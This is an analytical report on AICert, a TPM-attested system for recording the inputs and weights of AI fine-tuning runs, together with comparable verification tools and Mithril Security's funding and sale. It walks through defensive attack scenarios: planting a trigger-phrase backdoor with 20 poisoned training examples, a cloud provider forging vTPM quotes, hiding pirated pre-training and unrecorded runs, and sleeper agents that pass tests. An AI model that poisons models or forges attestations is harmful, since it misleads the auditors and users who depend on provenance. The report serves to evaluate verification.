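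Mithril's solution was to observe the training as it happened, so that nobody would have to repeat it. Huynh and Hardouin compare this to the US Department of Agriculture stationing inspectors in meat plants. In AICert, the measured software and the TPM serve the same purpose as those inspectors.

### From a waiting list to version 1.0

FLI and Mithril presented AICert's output as an AI bill of materials, or AIBOM. It lists the data, code and procedure used to make a model, much as a software bill of materials lists the components in a program. The US Army was also considering the idea, and requested information about it in November 2023 for an AI program called Project Linchpin.

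Aguirre and Millet argue that an AIBOM on its own has a "huge security hole" that a software bill of materials doesn't have, because nobody can confirm the list by retraining the model. They therefore wanted a trusted system to record the inputs and outputs of training and cryptographically tie the document to the weights. They report that Model Transparency, an existing project with similar aims, was impractical for training because it didn't support GPUs.

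They wanted the document to serve auditors, who need to know how a model was made, and users, who need to know that they are using the model the auditors examined. A user who has the weights can hash them and compare the result with the AIBOM. Mithril Security's *Welcome to AICert!* listed "benchmark linking", which would tie test results to the same weights, as still to come.

An early product page, Mithril Security's *AICert*, already lists FLI as a supporter and has a sign-up for a beta version. In that design, the builder would supply its own training code as a Docker image and could store the finished certificate on a public ledger. By 2024, AICert instead ran a single program, the open-source fine-tuning tool Axolotl, and the builder supplied only a configuration file.

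Using Axolotl made AICert less flexible but much easier to check. A Docker image can contain any code, so a verifier would have had to read a new program for every model. With Axolotl, the program stays the same and the verifier reads a short list of settings. The README still contains the phrase "use your preferred tooling for training", which is probably left over from the earlier plan.

Mithril last changed the code on 25 June 2024, four weeks before FLI and Mithril presented the project. Millet called it version 1.0, but the repository, Mithril Security's *aicert* (2023), shows no tagged releases. A tag is a permanent label that ties a version name to one exact state of the code. AICert depends on comparing hashes, so a verifier needs to know exactly which code to build. In practice, the verifier can use the code as it stood after the last change before the announcement.

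### One run, from command to record

The README's example starts from TinyLlama, a small language model with 1.1 billion parameters, and fine-tunes it on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with model answers. The machine is an Azure Standard_NC24ads_A100_v4, which has one NVIDIA A100 GPU. Suppose a startup does this and wants to prove it to a customer:

1. The startup builds a Mithril OS image that also contains AICert's server, a reverse proxy and Axolotl. A script uploads the image to Azure and saves the register values that it should produce. Later runs can reuse the image.
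2. The startup runs the command "aicert finetune". AICert starts a new Azure machine from the image, and the machine records its firmware and software in PCRs 0 to 13 as it boots.
3. The server hashes its TLS certificate into register 15. The startup's client checks a quote against the saved values, then opens an attested TLS connection.
4. The client sends the Axolotl configuration. The server downloads the model and the dataset, and hashes these inputs into register 14.
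5. The server builds a container with the inputs and runs Axolotl in it.
6. When training ends, the server hashes the new weights into register 8.
7. The server requests a final quote with all the register values, and the vTPM signs it.
8. The client receives the fine-tuned model and the AIBOM, a file called attestation.json.

The configuration in step 4 has to name exact versions. Hugging Face keeps every past version of a model or dataset and gives each a commit ID, a 40-digit hash. The example fixes, or "pins", TinyLlama to the version whose ID begins with 036fa465 and the Alpaca sample to the one whose ID begins with d05c1cb5. Without the pins, "the Alpaca dataset" could refer to a different version by the time the customer checks.

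In step 5, Mithril Security cuts off the container's network access, so Axolotl can use only the files the server has already gathered and hashed. If the container could fetch more data during the run, register 14 would hold an incomplete list of the inputs and the AIBOM would be of little use.

The host machine has a separate firewall that blocks everything except connections within the machine, DNS requests and two Azure addresses. The server evidently downloads the model and dataset under the containers' own network rules, because the host's rules would block the download. The README lists the host's rules in full but not the containers', which are the ones that keep extra data out of the training. A verifier would have to look for those in the code.

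One of the two Azure addresses supplies "userdata", a block of text that a customer can attach to a rented machine. Here the customer is the startup under suspicion, which could change the text without changing the image. An auditor of AICert should therefore check how the server uses that text.

Mithril Security claims that AICert causes no slowdown during training, which is plausible. TinyLlama's weights are about 2.2 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and an ordinary processor can hash that in seconds. The TPM is slow, but it doesn't need to process the whole file. tpm2-software (2020) documents a command that passes the TPM a hash that other software has calculated, so the TPM processes only 32 bytes.

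### Do the register numbers add up?

AICert's documentation, its README and the usual conventions for TPMs agree on most of the registers:

| Register | AICert's use | Usual use | Value in the README's sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 3 | Firmware | Firmware and its settings | Fixed |
| 4 | The Mithril OS kernel and the files it starts with | Boot code | Fixed |
| 8 | Fine-tuned weights | Free for the operating system | Not listed |
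| 12 and 13 | Kernel options and system extensions | The same | Zero |
| 14 | Base model and dataset | Free for the operating system | Not listed |
| 15 | The server's certificate | The machine's identity | Not listed |

strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* gives the usual meanings of registers 0 to 4, 8 and 14. The documentation for systemd, a widely used set of Linux system tools, gives those of registers 12, 13 and 15 in *TPM2 PCR MEASUREMENTS*.

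Mithril Security writes that registers 0 to 13 fill up at boot, but it puts the weights in register 8, which is in that range. If something had already written to register 8, the customer would have to account for that entry before checking the weights. This probably isn't a problem in practice, because systemd writes to registers 5, 11, 12, 13 and 15 but not to 8, and Mithril OS starts from a single file without the separate bootloader that often uses register 8. The register should therefore still be zero when training ends.

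Mithril's page on attestation also contradicts itself. Mithril first writes that the inputs and the weights go into the "last two PCRs", but later gives PCRs 14 and 8. An older plan probably explains this, since Huynh and Hardouin wrote in 2023 about putting the weights in "the last PCR".

Register 15 could cause confusion too, because systemd can use it to record the machine's identity. If both systemd and AICert write to it, the final value will depend on both entries. BlindLlama's second version used the same register for the hash of its application disk.

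The sample values for registers 1, 2 and 3 are identical because Azure's virtual firmware wrote only a standard end marker to each, which produces a well-known value. According to systemd, many physical machines also don't record the hardware details that belong in register 1. For assurance about the software, the customer relies mostly on register 0 for the firmware and register 4 for Mithril OS.

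Register 23 is unsuitable for AICert's own entries, even though strongSwan lists it for "Application Support". Ordinary software can use a TPM command to reset registers 16 and 23 to zero in the middle of a run, which would erase the record. Registers 8, 14 and 15 keep their contents until the machine restarts. Entries from a second run would therefore be added to those from the first, which is a good reason to start a new machine for each run.

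### What the customer recomputes

The customer first runs "aicert verify", which checks that a genuine TPM signed the quote and compares the boot registers with their expected values. It also checks the four containers in the image against hashes that the build script saved. It then prints the model, dataset, settings and computing power listed in the AIBOM.

A successful result means that the real AICert software fine-tuned a model. It doesn't mean that the startup used the right model or data, because the software has no information about which ones the customer expects. The customer has to check the entries in registers 8, 14 and 15 by hand.

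To check the inputs, the customer looks up the two pinned versions on Hugging Face and compares their commit IDs with those in the AIBOM. Mithril's instructions appear to swap the two hash types. They tell users to expect SHA-256 hashes for commits and SHA-1 hashes for other files, but the pins in the example are SHA-1 commit IDs. A customer who followed them literally could reject a valid record.

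The customer then needs to know that the list in the AIBOM is the list that the machine recorded. Call the hash of the model entry M, the hash of the dataset entry D and the hash of the fine-tuned weights W. If AICert enters M first and D second, the extend rule gives:

PCR14 = SHA-256(SHA-256(0 || M) || D)

PCR8 = SHA-256(0 || W)

The real record may contain more entries, such as the configuration, but the calculation works the same way. The customer computes W from the weights the startup delivered. If both results match the signed quote, those weights came from a run with those inputs. The certificate in register 15 matters less here because it protected the startup's connection during the run, and the customer never connects to that machine.

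The figure for computing power comes from Hugging Face's Transformers library, which Axolotl uses for training. The library doesn't read a counter on the GPU. It estimates the number of operations as roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, three times the usual estimate for running a model. If the 2,000 Alpaca examples average 200 tokens each, one pass through them takes:

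6 × 1.1 billion × 400,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10^15 operations

Mithril Security argues, correctly, that this method is more accurate than multiplying the GPU's top speed by the length of the run. An A100 can do at most about 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second at the precision normally used for training. If the run took five minutes, the top-speed method would give 9.4 × 10^16 operations, about 35 times too many, because it assumes the GPU runs at full speed even when it is waiting or working more slowly. An error of that size would matter a great deal for the limits on total training computation that FLI wanted to make enforceable.

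### Changing one training example

Suppose the startup rewrites one of the 2,000 Alpaca answers to recommend the startup's own product. The altered file has a different hash, so uploading it to Hugging Face produces a different commit ID.

If the startup pins the new version, the AIBOM will list it. "aicert verify" will still succeed, because AICert ran correctly. The customer will notice the change only by comparing the commit ID with the one for the original dataset.

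The startup could instead edit the AIBOM afterwards and put the original commit ID back. The customer would then calculate a value for register 14 that didn't match the one in the signed quote. To make them match, the startup would have to break SHA-256 or forge the TPM's signature.

If the startup pins the original version, the server downloads the original file and the altered answer never reaches the model.

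The customer can detect the change in the data only from register 14. Register 8 wouldn't help. The altered example would probably lead to different weights, but so might a second run on exactly the same data.

### Changing one firewall rule

Suppose the startup leaves the dataset alone but adds a rule to the host's firewall so that the machine can contact a server the startup controls. The firewall rules are part of the Mithril OS image, which the machine measures into register 4 before starting it. The register 4 value in the README's sample begins with dd2ccfeb, and the extra rule would produce a completely different value.

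Before sending the configuration, the startup's own client compares register 4 with the saved value and closes the connection if they differ. But the startup controls that client and could remove the check. Training would then go ahead, and the vTPM would sign a genuine quote containing the wrong value for register 4, but the customer's copy of AICert would reject the quote.

This works only if the customer has the right value to compare it with. The build script generates the expected values from whatever image it has just built, so an image with an extra firewall rule would pass if the customer accepted the startup's file of values. The customer should instead build the image from Mithril's published code, or get the values from somebody it trusts who has done so. The README gives only "a sample measurement file" and no official list. If two builds of the same code produce slightly different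 images, the customer's value for register 4 won't match even when the startup has changed nothing.

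## What an AICert record proves and what it leaves open

If the customer builds the image, checks the quote and finds that every register matches, they know that Mithril's software ran Axolotl on a specific base model, dataset and configuration, and that this run produced the weights the startup delivered. Mithril and FLI claimed considerably more for AICert, and some of their claims conflict with their own list of limitations.

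### "Irrefutable proof of model provenance"

Aguirre and Millet use this phrase, as does Mithril Security in the documentation. The phrase is nearly accurate if "provenance" means only the inputs and output of one run. The startup can't edit the record afterwards, but it could write anything in an ordinary model card, the description developers publish alongside a model.

But the proof holds only if the vTPM is trustworthy and AICert's own code works as intended. Mithril Security says users have to trust that its operating system, server and verification software contain no backdoors, and it asks the community to inspect them. Aguirre and Millet acknowledged that no third party had audited the code. If a bug let Axolotl read a file the server hadn't hashed, the signature would still be valid, but the signed list of inputs would be incomplete.

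Mithril Security claims much more on the product page, and calls the record irrefutable proof that a model comes from a "trustworthy and unbiased training procedure". A TPM can't measure either quality. The company is more careful in its technical documentation, where it explains that AICert certifies only that some code ran on some data, and that somebody else has to check what the code and data contain.

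Mithril Security also promises users proof about "the model they talk to". A customer who can hash the weights gets that proof, but someone who uses the model through a website can't check that the startup is serving the model in the record. For that, the machine that serves the model would also have to attest to the model's weights, as in BlindLlama.

### The cloud provider as a trusted third party

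AICert's trust model includes a cloud provider that Mithril says "is trusted". The provider runs the machine, supplies the vTPM and vouches for the key that signs the quote, so it is a trusted third party in the ordinary sense. Aguirre and Millet, however, write that modern hardware can certify training "without relying on a trusted third party but rather on cryptographic methods".

The claim is easier to defend if it means that no inspector has to watch the training. It would also be closer to true with a physical TPM, because the verifier would rely on the chip's maker instead of the cloud company. But AICert ran only on Azure, using Azure's vTPM.

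A dishonest provider could forge a record without breaking any cryptography. Suppose the startup has secretly trained a model on pirated books and wants a record showing that it used Alpaca. The provider would need to do four things:

1. Copy the boot values from a genuine AICert machine.
2. Calculate register 14 from the public entries for TinyLlama and Alpaca.
3. Hash the secretly trained weights and calculate register 8 from the result.
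4. Put these values into a vTPM, which is only software, and sign the quote.

The customer's copy of AICert would accept the result, and the manual checks would succeed as well.

A cloud company has little reason to sign false quotes for a small startup, but the risk is much greater when one state is checking another. If two countries agreed to limit AI training, and a developer used a cloud company in its own country, the government could order that company to sign false quotes and keep quiet about it. The other country would then receive a record that looked valid. Because AICert supported only Azure, any country using it to check the United States would have had to trust an American company.

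If the training moved to a cloud in the other country, the provider there could copy the developer's weights and data from unencrypted memory. A provider in a neutral country might work, but both sides would have to trust it completely.

Aguirre and Millet planned to add support for Azure's confidential GPUs next. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system built with Intel TDX, which encrypts a whole virtual machine, and a confidential NVIDIA H100. The system hashes the inputs and outputs of fine-tuning. The verifier trusts Intel and NVIDIA instead of the company hosting the machine.

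They tested it on three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters and report at most 2.27% overhead compared with the same job on the same protected hardware. With the dataset in protected memory, the record added about half a minute to a run of four and a half hours. Mithril published no timings for its claim that AICert causes no slowdown, but the extra work in AICert is similar, so these results support the claim.

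Confidential hardware helps less with a treaty. Intel and NVIDIA are both American, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object to verification hardware from a handful of vendors because rival states can't base an agreement on one firm's supply chain. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks, which a government could carry out in a data center on its own territory.

### No copyrighted data

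Millet writes that AICert "finally" lets AI companies prove that they didn't train a model on copyrighted data, biased data or personal data used without consent. Aguirre and Millet likewise write that a verifier can confirm that a model wasn't trained on copyrighted data.

A hash identifies a dataset without describing it. A reader can't tell from the digits d05c1cb5 that the Alpaca sample contains 2,000 instructions and answers, or what they are about. A publisher that suspects a startup of training on its novel can't search for the novel's hash either. If the dataset is one large file, its hash is computed from the whole file and bears no resemblance to the hash of the novel alone.

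One example is enough to prove that a dataset contains copyrighted text, but proving that it contains none requires access to the data and a check of all of it. A customer could read the Alpaca sample in a few days, but not the trillions of words used to train a large model. Even reading everything might not show whether a company may train on the data. An OpenAI model wrote the original Alpaca answers, so permission to use them depends partly on OpenAI's terms, which aren't in the file.

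AICert works only with public data, so the customer can always download the dataset and inspect it. Developers with secret datasets can't use AICert, even though outsiders most need proof in those cases.

One way round this is to have a measured program inspect the data, so that no outsider needs to see it. PAL\*M can attest to statistics about a private dataset this way. Chantasantitam and colleagues tested it on BookCorpus, a large collection of books. When the data fitted in protected memory, the measurements added only a few seconds to a 332-minute job. When the program had to fetch records from an ordinary disk and hash each one, the job took 577 minutes.

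AICert could have used the same method to run a copyright filter and record the result in a register, but the proof would be only as good as the filter. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a cryptographic version that keeps the samples hidden. The proof fails if the developer uses a sample that the rules don't allow, but somebody still has to decide which samples to allow.

Another option is a fingerprint that lets people compare training datasets without having the data itself. Trail of Bits' *Datasig* (2025) introduces a tool that makes such fingerprints for AIBOMs. A comparison might reveal that a startup's dataset closely resembles a known pirated collection. It couldn't show that the rest of the dataset was free of copyrighted work, because it only detects similarity to the collections being compared.

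### No backdoors

Aguirre and Millet contradict themselves about backdoors. They write that a verifier can confirm that fine-tuning "did not introduce any backdoors", but near the end of the same article they say the project has not yet addressed how to detect poisoned models and datasets.

An AICert record can be accurate even when the training data is malicious. Suppose a startup writes a dataset of 2,000 examples, and 20 of them teach the model to recommend a fraudulent website whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. AICert would record the dataset correctly, and every hash would match. To discover the problem, a customer would have to find the 20 examples by reading the data, or happen to use the phrase in a prompt.

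Mithril Security makes a weaker claim in its documentation, that an AIBOM "makes it harder" to poison a model. This is fair, because the startup has to put its poisoned examples in a public file and can't later deny having used them. If a customer discovers the backdoor a year later, the record will show which dataset to examine and which other models used it. AICert is therefore more useful for tracing a backdoor than for ruling one out.

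### The base model and the runs nobody recorded

AICert's claim about computing power is most reliable for a single run. The customer can check the AIBOM's figure, because the formula needs only the model's size and the number of tokens, and the customer can count both. FLI, however, wanted to enforce limits on all the computing used to make a model, most of which normally goes into the base model.

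Mithril Security's own example shows the scale of the gap. The "3T" in the base model's full name stands for three trillion training tokens. The same formula gives:

6 × 1.1 billion × 3 trillion ≈ 2 × 10^22 operations

The fine-tuning run took about 2.6 × 10^15 operations, so the record covers roughly one part in 7.5 million of the total. AICert downloads and hashes the base model, which proves what file the startup used but not how it was made, what data went into it or whether anyone tampered with it. If the startup had chosen Mithril's own PoisonGPT as its base, AICert would have issued an equally valid record.

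A developer could exploit this by training TinyLlama on pirated books on its own machines, uploading the result under a new name, and then using AICert to fine-tune that model on a few harmless examples. The AIBOM would be accurate but would not mention the pirated books. A customer should therefore be suspicious of an unfamiliar base model and ask for a record of how the developer made it.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the point more strongly: "if pre-training is not verifiable, nothing downstream is". Pre-training is the long first stage that produces a base model. They are right about claims that cover the whole model, such as the total computing power used or the absence of copyrighted data, but overstate the problem for narrower claims. For example, a hospital that trusts the publisher of a base model might still want proof that a startup fine-tuned it on the agreed dataset.

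The record also can't reveal other runs. The startup might try 50 sets of training options on ordinary machines, pick the best and repeat only that one with AICert, so the customer would see one short run. Aguirre and Millet complained that companies leave unplanned runs out of their documentation, but with AICert the company still chooses which runs to record and can throw away any record it dislikes. A public log that listed every AICert run when it started would expose the discarded records, but not training on other machines, which an inspector would have to find by tracking chips, electricity or data centers.

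### The disclosed limits and RAND's note

Besides the missing audit and poisoned data, Aguirre and Millet list several practical limits. AICert worked only for fine-tuning, only on Azure, and only with data publicly available online, and nobody had tested its robustness. Mithril Security warns in the documentation, "Do not use it in production!"

These caveats are candid, and together they rule out most of the uses the partners advertised. For instance, a regulator couldn't have used AICert to check how a company trained a frontier model from scratch on private data.

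*AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), published by the American research institute RAND, recommends safeguards that organizations can use at each stage of an AI system's life. Its page on confidential computing lists AICert under off-the-shelf solutions, alongside Intel SGX and Google Cloud. RAND repeats the production warning, noting that AICert was still under development as of August 2025.

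RAND's note probably isn't an independent assessment. Its wording is almost the same as Mithril's, and it cites only Mithril's own pages for AICert. Describing AICert as "still under development" was also generous by then, since Mithril had last changed the code in June 2024 and H Company had since bought the startup.

### Two alternatives: a trusted platform and an attested test

In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) credit AICert with strong platform integrity but criticize its "coarse runtime visibility" and custom file format. Their own system openly relies on a trusted third party. A developer sends a model, a dataset and settings to a training platform, which runs the job, hashes everything and signs an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) in CycloneDX, a standard format. The developer can't log in or run its own code. Whoever operates the platform could forge any record,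 so Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency might back the platform.

Producing a record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or 231. But the tests used only one consumer graphics card (an RTX 3060), and the software supports only certain TensorFlow models. Poisoned data in a valid format still gets through, as it does with AICert.

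*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for examining a finished model instead of its training. An auditor sends encrypted test questions to an enclave, and the developer sends encrypted weights. The enclave runs the test and signs the score together with hashes of the model and the test. The developer never sees the questions, so it is harder for them to train a model on those questions. Such a system would have supplied the "benchmark linking" that Mithril listed as coming soon.

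Schnabl and colleagues used Amazon's Nitro enclaves, so the verifier has to trust Amazon. They ran 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks on a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary CPU and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU; the 21.7 times they report is the ratio for the ordinary CPU. Most of the gap comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU, and they expect confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

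A good test score wouldn't rule out a sleeper agent that behaves well during tests. But the score would at least be tied to a particular set of weights, and an AICert record could then tie those weights to a dataset.

### Proof without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that someone carried out a computation correctly. The verifier can check it without seeing the private data or trusting a cloud company or a chipmaker. However, producing the proof takes a lot of computation.

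*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews a system that proves individual steps of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step takes 122 to 249 seconds, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a 250-step run that normally takes a minute or less would take 8 to 17 hours.

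Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider it impractical with current techniques to prove every step of training a large language model, so they prove a test result instead. The auditor chooses the test only after the developer has committed to the weights. Proving the main operations on a 512-token text took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

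Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to make proofs of pre-training affordable. The table compares their proposal with the systems above:

| | What it covers | Whom or what the verifier trusts | Extra cost | Tested on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AICert | One fine-tuning run | The cloud provider and Mithril's code | None, according to Mithril | An example with a 1.1-billion-parameter model |
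| PAL\*M | Data preparation, training, tests and use | Intel and NVIDIA | Up to 2.27% for fine-tuning | Fine-tuning of models with up to 8 billion parameters |
| AIBoMGen | One training run | The platform's operator | Under 0.4 seconds per record | Small TensorFlow models |
| Attestable Audits | A test result | Amazon | 2.2 times an ordinary CPU | A compressed 8-billion-parameter model |
| Zero-knowledge fine-tuning | One step | The mathematics and the proof software | About 1,000 times | Models with 3 to 13 billion parameters |
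| Proposal for pre-training | A whole run, by sampling | The proof software and the auditor's network device | 2% to 10%, estimated | Not yet built |

Under the proposal, the developer publishes hashes of the training plan, the dataset and the starting weights before training begins, and hashes of intermediate results during training. A device belonging to the auditor sits on the network cables and hashes the traffic between machines, so that the developer can't invent a run. The auditor then picks steps at random, and the developer has to prove that those steps agree with the hashes.

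Sampling lets the auditor check a result with little computation. If a fraction p of the numbers in a result are wrong, the chance that k random checks miss all of them is (1 − p)^k. With 1% wrong and 4,605 checks, that is about 10^-20. But the auditor first has to pick a step in which the developer cheated. If the developer cheated in 100 steps out of a million and the auditor examined 1,000, the chance of finding at least one of the 100 would be only about 10%. That might be good enough for enforcing a limit on computing power, but it is a weak defense against a backdoor that needs only a little poisoned data.

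For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the overhead would add $2 million to $10 million to the cost of a $100 million training run. Most of this would come from making the GPUs give exactly the same results every time, which slowed a much smaller model by 1.6% to 8.2%. The developer could also commit to a computing limit in advance. Each step's proof would add that step's computing to a running total, and would fail if the total passed the limit.

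They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust the weights, at a useful scale. If that is infeasible, they would have to redesign the protocol. The protocol also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of their weights for each token), both now common in frontier AI. The auditor's device can monitor only the cables it is attached to, so a developer could still train undetected on a second, undeclared cluster.

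## Funding, change of direction and sale to H Company

AICert needed an outside audit, support for private data and more than one cloud provider before anyone could rely on it, which would have taken engineers and money. Mithril had announced only one round of investment. Months before AICert came out, its chief executive had also promised the company's resources to a different product.

### The €1.2 million round

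In May 2023, Mithril announced that it had raised €1.2 million (about $1.31 million by Nordic 9's conversion) in a pre-seed round, usually a startup's first money from professional investors. Huynh dated the round to 2022. Both dates may be right, because startups often announce a round months after it closes.

According to Help Net Security's *Mithril Security raises €1.2 million to protect data privacy in AI*, three funds led the round: CyberImpact, a French cybersecurity fund; Polytechnique Ventures, a French fund for technology that comes out of research; and ITFarm, a Japanese fund in Silicon Valley that had invested in Zoom. The startup incubator at the University of California, Berkeley, also invested when Mithril joined its program. Nordic 9 lists Auriga instead of CyberImpact, but its other three names match, so the two names probably refer to the same backer.

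Mithril said the money was for BlindBox, its tool for running a whole Docker application in an enclave. But if the investors paid in 2022, some of the money probably went to BlindAI and to Quarkslab's audit. BlindBox didn't remain the main product for long, since Huynh was presenting BlindLlama by September 2023.

Millet wanted Mithril's software to do for data sent to outside systems what HTTPS had done for the web. Huynh had moved to California to help the company sell in North America, and Millet said Mithril was preparing a second funding round for the end of 2023.

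Mithril doesn't seem to have announced a second funding round. Neither Millet's summer 2024 update nor Sifted's report on the sale mentions one. Mithril could have raised money without announcing it, and the French company register would be the place to check.

### OpenAI's grant

OpenAI started its Cybersecurity Grant Program in June 2023 to help people who defend computer systems use AI. Huynh argued that defenders may adopt AI more slowly than attackers because they hesitate to send sensitive data to an AI company. A security team investigating a break-in, for example, might want a chatbot to read its network logs without showing them to the chatbot's operator.

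The OpenAI grant paid for BlindLlama version 2. Mithril Security created the code repository on 19 December 2023 and labeled it as work for the grant. The repository contains the main software Huynh had promised, so Mithril appears to have done what OpenAI paid for, though it still called the result a prototype.

Huynh's announcement doesn't give the amount or suggest that OpenAI planned to use the software in its own services. BlindLlama's license might have deterred some companies, because it requires anyone who modifies the software and offers it online to share their changes. AIGovTool and AICert have a more permissive license without this condition.

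### No published figure for FLI's support

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) doesn't appear to have published whether it paid Mithril, or how much. FLI wrote in 2023 that it had "partnered" with Mithril, and Mithril used the same word. Aguirre and Millet called the work an "ongoing collaboration" in 2024. Mithril's early product page for AICert listed FLI as a supporter, which could mean that FLI gave money, advice or just permission to use its name.

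Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) lists 16 grants, from $22,000 for the Center for AI Safety to $1,858,000 for FAR AI, a research organization, but none for Mithril. *2023 Grants*, a page on FLI's website, names the same 16 recipients but presents the list as only "some" of the year's institutional grants. The 16 grants total about $8.6 million, and FLI spent $9.9 million on grantmaking that year. The remaining $1.3 million or so would have had to cover any other institutional grants as well as things like fellowships and research on nuclear war.

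The lists for the following year are less complete. Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) gives amounts for six grants, which total $4.2 million of the $8.4 million the institute spent on grantmaking. Mithril isn't among them, and Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants* names the same recipients.

A payment to Mithril might not have counted as a grant, because Mithril was a company. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 accounts, *Statements of Financial Position*, list grants to charitable organizations ($9.9 million) separately from program services ($5.4 million). A contract with a software company would fit better under program services, but the accounts don't break that figure down. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* gives totals and senior staff pay from the organization's tax filings but doesn't name suppliers.

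FLI spent $16.3 million in 2023, so a $100,000 payment to Mithril would have been about 0.6% of its spending and easy to miss in these figures. The same payment would have equaled nearly 8% of the only investment Mithril had announced. Any money from FLI would have come mostly from its endowment, which came from a 2021 donation by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

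| Source | When | Amount | What it supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CyberImpact, Polytechnique Ventures, ITFarm and the Berkeley incubator | 2022 or 2023 | €1.2 million | BlindBox, according to the announcement, and probably BlindAI |
| OpenAI | Around the end of 2023 | Not published | BlindLlama version 2 |
| FLI | 2023 and 2024 | Not published; possibly no money at all | AIGovTool and AICert |

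### LaVague

In early 2024, Huynh wrote in a blog post quoted by Sifted that "Mithril Security resources will be poured into developing LaVague". LaVague was an open-source framework for building web agents, which are AI systems that operate websites on a person's behalf.

LaVague was mainly used for web automation, especially testing. Suppose an online shop wants to check after every update that customers can still log in and pay. A developer normally writes a script that fills in the forms, clicks the buttons and checks the results. With LaVague, the developer could describe the test in plain English, and a language model would work out the steps.

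LaVague had little to do with secure hardware and didn't need an enclave. It was for software developers who wanted to save time, whereas Mithril had been trying to sell privacy to hospitals and banks.

Sifted doesn't report why Huynh made the change, but money is one likely reason. If a team of eight cost €80,000 a person each year, €1.2 million would cover staff for just under two years, with nothing left for GPUs, rent or an audit. These figures are illustrative, not Mithril's own. A company of that size that received its money in 2022 would have been running short by early 2024 unless it had other income.

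Mithril also had little that a hospital could safely buy. It had stopped maintaining BlindAI and was still telling developers not to send confidential data to BlindLlama. NVIDIA and the large cloud companies were about to sell confidential GPUs themselves, which made it harder for a small startup to stand out.

Few developers were following the secure-hardware projects closely. By spring 2025, AICert had 15 stars on GitHub and BlindLlama version 2 had 12, not many more than AIGovTool. Investors, meanwhile, were putting large sums into agents. H Company raised $220 million in May 2024, a few months after Huynh's announcement and before releasing a product.

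Some of Mithril Security's staff evidently kept working on secure hardware for at least half a year after Huynh's post, so the change of direction was less complete than it sounded. The company was still changing AICert's code on 25 June 2024, and FLI presented the project on 23 July. After 26 August, Mithril was still advising BlindAI's users about the Intel keys that Ermolov had extracted.

Mithril's priorities were unclear from its public statements that summer. Millet reviewed three years of the company's work without mentioning LaVague, and promised news of "ongoing new contracts". The FLI article on AICert described Mithril as a specialist in confidential AI. A company considering AIGovTool could have read both without learning that the chief executive had committed Mithril's resources to web agents.

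### The roadmap of summer 2024

Millet's update also set out what Mithril planned to add to its security products. The last recorded changes to the public code give a rough idea of what followed:

| Planned feature | Deadline | Last recorded change to the public code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIGovTool on GPUs | End of 2024 | 30 November 2023 |
| Shared ownership of a model in AIGovTool | 2025 | 30 November 2023 |
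| A slow-down switch in AIGovTool | 2025 | 30 November 2023 |
| Confidential fine-tuning in AICert | Mid-2025 | 25 June 2024 |
| BlindLlama on other clouds besides Azure | "About to be done" | 20 March 2025 |

Mithril made its last recorded changes to both FLI prototypes before it and FLI presented AICert. None of the four new features for the prototypes appeared in the public code.

GPU support was the most important of the four, because AIGovTool couldn't run a large language model at a useful speed without it. The deadline is slightly ambiguous, because Millet wrote "by the end of the year" in a list of improvements planned for 2025.

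Millet named the other two AIGovTool features but did not describe them. Shared ownership presumably meant that several parties would have to agree before an enclave could receive a model or a larger quota. This could have made a loan between countries more acceptable, since the borrower would no longer depend on a single custodian.

A slow-down switch would presumably have let the custodian reduce the borrower's use of a model, whereas the existing off-switch could only end it. In a billing dispute, for example, a startup could have limited a hospital to running 50 X-rays a day through the model instead of 500, enough for its most urgent patients.

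Confidential fine-tuning was meant to remove AICert's restriction to public data. It would have needed machines with encrypted memory, which is probably why Aguirre and Millet planned to support Azure's confidential GPUs first.

These were sensible priorities, but the roadmap had serious gaps. It didn't include an outside audit of either prototype or address AIGovTool's main weakness, which was that a borrower could physically attack the hardware.

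BlindLlama's move to other clouds seemed the closest of the plans to completion. Millet called it Mithril's main priority and said it was in final testing. But the public instructions for version 2 still cover only Azure, and their main example uses Llama 2, a model from July 2023.

The repository's last recorded change came after H Company bought Mithril. This is weak evidence that anyone was still developing BlindLlama, because GitHub updates the date of the last change for any edit, including a corrected link or an automatic update to a dependency.

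The records for Mithril Security's *aigovtool* (2023) and for BlindLlama version 2 run to 1 April 2025, and those for AICert to 12 May 2025. The code may have changed since then. Millet offered customers early access to the new AIGovTool and custom versions of BlindLlama for their own servers, so Mithril may also have worked on these features privately. But AICert and AIGovTool were meant to be open-source tools that outsiders could inspect, which they couldn't do with private code.

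### Why H Company bought Mithril

H Company is a Paris startup that builds AI agents. Its $220 million seed round was almost 170 times as large as Mithril's pre-seed round, but three of H's five founders left within months. Two sources told Sifted that H completed its purchase of Mithril in the second half of 2024. Sifted doesn't report a price, and neither Huynh nor H replied to its questions.

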